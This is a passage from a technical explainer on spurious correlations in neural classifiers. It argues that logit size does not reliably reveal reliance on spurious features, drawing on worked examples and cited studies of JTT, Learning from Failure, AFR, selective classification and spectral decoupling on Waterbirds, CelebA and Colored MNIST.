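Language models could differ from image classifiers in this respect, and probably also from each other. In a model trained with the z-loss, for instance, this common amount varies less between inputs. A method based on raw logits may also do well for reasons unrelated to that amount, such as how it combines scores over the tokens of an answer. To check, one can subtract the log-partition from every logit and recompute the score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any accuracy the score loses in detecting errors must have come from the common amount that softmax discards.

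## Does logit size reveal reliance on a spurious feature?

Smaller logits don't necessarily mean less bias, even if a biased network has large logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant below 1 shrinks them all without changing the network's relative reliance on each feature.

### Dividing every logit by 10

Dividing the weights and biases of a trained classifier's last layer by 10 makes every logit norm ten times smaller. As with temperature scaling, the predictions stay the same, and so does the accuracy on every group.

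Suppose a bird classifier uses only the background and outputs a logit of 8 for water and −8 for land. Dividing the logits by 10 gives 0.8 and −0.8, which lowers its confidence from 0.9997 to 0.69, but it still misclassifies every waterbird on land. Similarly, multiplying an unbiased classifier's logits by 10 makes it look far more confident without making it biased.

So any benefit of SD must come from a change in training, where the size of the logits affects the gradients. A smaller logit norm at the end of training is not evidence that the network learned different features. On Colored MNIST, for instance, the SD network still used colour.

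### Norms when two cues disagree

The logit norm is also a poor way to identify images that go against the bias. The background-only classifier gives the same logit, 8, to a waterbird on water and a landbird on water. Telling them apart requires the labels, which make the signed logit 8 for the waterbird and −8 for the landbird.

If the classifier also uses the bird's shape, the two cues partly cancel when they disagree. Suppose shape always contributes 2 to the signed logit, and the background adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

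| Background's contribution | Signed logit, cues agree | Signed logit, cues disagree | Ratio of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 18 | 20 | −16 | 1.25 |

The logit norms differ most when the two cues are about equally strong. The norms are equal in a classifier that ignores the background and nearly equal in one that relies almost entirely on it. A gap in norms therefore doesn't measure how biased a classifier is.

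### Early mistakes as a sign of bias

Methods for finding images that go against the bias use the loss or the probability of the true class rather than the size of the logit. With two classes, both depend on the logit's size and whether its sign matches the label, so these methods need the labels.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that the signal is clearest early in training. They used coloured digits in which colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit had 50.3% accuracy on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. The same correlation did almost no harm when the task was to name the colour.

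The training losses showed the same contrast. In the harmful case, the loss on images that followed the bias quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on images that went against it rose at first and began to fall only later. In the harmless case, the two losses were nearly identical. The gap in loss therefore reflected whether the network used the correlation, not just whether the data contained it.

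Learning from Failure deliberately biases the first of its two networks, through a loss whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability of the true class. With q = 0.5, this triples the influence of an example at p = 0.9 relative to one at p = 0.1. The second network weights each example by

first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

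An image with losses of 4 and 1 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with losses of 0.02 and 0.5 gets 0.04. When 99.5% of the coloured training digits followed the bias, this weighting raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%.

JTT is simpler and uses its first network's mistakes on the training images to guess which images belong to the disadvantaged groups. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that these mistakes on the Waterbirds dataset included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%).

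But going by the rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group, slightly more than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, which follow the bias. A high loss can mark a rare class as well as a misleading background, and the researchers suggest that the network found these images hard because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they were useful for retraining.

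### Memorising the exceptions

JTT has to stop training its first network early. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) worked well, and stopping much earlier or later worked worse. A network that trains for too long may fit every training image and leave no mistakes to collect.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) use data similar to Puli and colleagues' shortcut task, where a linear model used noise to memorise the exceptions. Without the noise, their model first learns the spurious feature. It can then fit the exceptions only by shifting to the core feature, and it ends up generalising well. With the noise, its training loss goes to zero without that shift.

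The proof is for a linear model with many noise coordinates and very weak weight decay. In the limit of a large training set, if the spurious feature is large enough, the model classifies every training example correctly, but its predictions on new examples follow the spurious attribute.

An invented example shows what this does to the logits. Suppose the background contributes 2 to the logit early in training and 4 later. By then, each exception's own details contribute 8 towards its correct label:

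| Image | Early in training | Training images, after memorisation | New images, after memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bias | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Goes against it | −2 | −4 + 8 = 4 | −4 |

The entries are signed logits. They separate the two kinds of image early in training and on new images, but not on the training images after memorisation. The norms are equal within every column, so they never separate the two kinds.

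A Waterbirds network that relies on the background can fit the training data by memorising only the 240 exceptions among 4,795 images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that networks' tendency to memorise fewer examples helps explain why enlarging them can reduce accuracy on minority groups even as average accuracy improves. Giving the minority more weight did not prevent this in large networks, but discarding part of the majority did.

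Not every network gets this far. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds that fitted only some of the exceptions:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

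In this network, training mistakes still reveal the disadvantaged groups. You et al. also switched off up to three of the network's channels, choosing those with the largest gradients for each group. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 points on the minority groups but by at most 2.2 on the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable, which supports their view that these channels help the network memorise exceptions. However, the minority groups probably contain more images close to the decision boundary, where predictions are easier to flip, and this could also explain the larger changes in their training accuracy.

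### Reading the signal on new images

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) avoids the problem by measuring confidence on images the network hasn't trained on. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues train an ordinary network to convergence on 80% of the training set, typically to almost 100% accuracy. They then retrain only its last layer on the other 20%, weighting each image in proportion to e^(−γp) times a factor that balances the classes, where p is the probability the network gives the true class and γ is a tuned constant. With γ = 4.4, an image at p = 0.02 gets about 68 times the weight of a same-class image at p = 0.98.

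On Waterbirds, this value of γ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training data range from 1% to 73%. On CelebA, AFR correctly gave more weight to blond people, but blond women, who outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 in the training set, received much more of the total weight than blond men.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a separate neural network to find the best weights from the first network's predictions and the true labels. This second network couldn't balance the CelebA groups either. They conclude that no function of the predictions and labels can balance them. With two classes, the predicted probabilities and the label determine the signed logit, so the result is fairly direct evidence that the signed logit doesn't contain enough information to balance the groups, even on new images.

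Bayat and colleagues also use predictions on images left out of training, but to shift the logits of a second network. Their method, memorisation-aware training, adds the logarithm of each class's calibrated held-out probability to that class's logit during training. In a two-class task where the true class has a held-out probability of 0.1, this lowers the signed logit by log 9, or about 2.2, so the network must produce a signed logit 2.2 higher to reach the same loss. If the held-out probability is 0.9, the signed logit it needs is 2.2 lower.

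The method increases the signed logits of the exceptions relative to those of other images. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. Reducing reliance on a spurious feature evidently doesn't require equal or small logits.

### Abstention and group gaps

If a network is confidently wrong on the exceptions, abstaining on its least confident inputs won't remove those mistakes. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets with spurious attributes. Average accuracy improved on all five as the networks answered fewer inputs, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.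 On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered half the inputs, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

Their explanation depends on how the signed logits are distributed within a group. Suppose the distribution is symmetric and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean, as it is for a bell curve. Then raising the confidence threshold always improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and always worsens it for a group that starts below 50%.

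For example, let the signed logits follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, centred at −0.5 for the worst group and at 3 for everyone else:

| Minimum norm for an answer | Worst group answered | Worst-group accuracy | Others answered | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 70% | 99% |
| 4 | 5% | 23% | 31% | 99.9% |

An answer with a larger logit is more likely to be wrong in the worst group but more likely to be right in the other groups.

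The condition fits CelebA, where worst-group accuracy started below 50%, but not Waterbirds or the X-rays. In those datasets, worst-group accuracy started above 50%, but the worst group's distribution was skewed towards confident mistakes.

Abstention can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups even when it helps every group. Jones and colleagues compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but abstains without regard to group. The real networks did substantially worse on the worst group. The researchers prove that this must happen if the groups' signed logits follow bell curves of equal width with different centres.

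Shrinking the logits doesn't help, because dividing all the signed logits by 10 leaves their order and signs unchanged. If the threshold is also divided by 10, a two-class network answers exactly the same inputs. However, training with group DRO made the distributions more alike across groups, and worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the networks abstained more.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024) tests abstention in a different setting, predicting income from tabular data. Abstaining reduced the error rate but not the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups, and methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures. The models abstained based on estimates of uncertainty, not logit size, so these results are evidence about abstention more than about logits. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups,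 so a model that abstains on uncertain inputs will serve those groups less often, even if its confidence values are accurate.

### Large learning rates and confident mistakes

Large logits may even help a network unlearn a spurious feature. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger learning rates made networks more robust to spurious features across a range of datasets and architectures. They trained most of the networks to 100% training accuracy, so these networks fitted the training data equally well but had learned different things from it.

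Their explanation is that large steps make the weights and logits grow quickly while the network still relies mainly on the spurious feature. Its mistakes on the exceptions then become so confident that they dominate the cross-entropy loss.

In their version of Colored MNIST, 2.5% of the training images go against the bias. The figures below are for a simplified two-class network that uses only colour:

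| Logit norm | Exceptions' share of the loss | Exceptions' share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 16% |
| 4 | 85% | 58% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The gradient column compares how strongly each group, in total, pulls on the logits. The two pulls balance at a norm of log(0.975/0.025), or 3.66. With small steps, a colour-only network would reach that norm and stay there until it learned something else. A large step can overshoot it, and the exceptions then push strongly against using colour.

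Barsbey and colleagues prove that the exceptions dominate the loss as the logits grow. They also show that, across learning rates, test accuracy correlates strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from the exceptions at any point in training. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the learning rate could raise the accuracy and the share for different reasons. Changing the scale of the logits without changing the learning rate would be a better test. The researchers describe their account as far from complete.

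It also conflicts with the suggestion by Puli and colleagues that a large learning rate and strong weight decay helped ERM on CelebA by keeping the logits small. Both could be right if the logits grow rapidly early in training and are restrained later. The experiments also differ, since most of Barsbey and colleagues' networks had no weight decay. SD restrains the logits, while the mechanism Barsbey and colleagues propose depends on large ones, so if SD and large learning rates both reduce bias, they probably do so in different ways.

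### What spectral decoupling does to the signal

When a network can fit every training image freely, SD gives them all the same signed logit. A waterbird on land then has the same logit norm and the same loss as a waterbird on water, so logit size can't distinguish the groups in the training data. This is an inference from the formula for the optimum, not a result from an experiment.

Ordinary training can preserve more of the signal in logit size, because in the linear case it approaches the max-margin classifier, which sets only a minimum for the signed logits and lets easy examples exceed it.

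The CelebA variant of SD has a separate target for each class, so its training logits would differ by hair colour. Treating smaller logits as a sign of bias would pick out dark-haired people, whatever their gender.

A network with equal training logits may still rely on the spurious feature, since it can also reach them by memorising the exceptions. A JTT-style list of its training mistakes would then be empty, as it would be for a network that uses the bird's shape. The two networks' signed logits could still differ on new images, where the memorised details would be missing.
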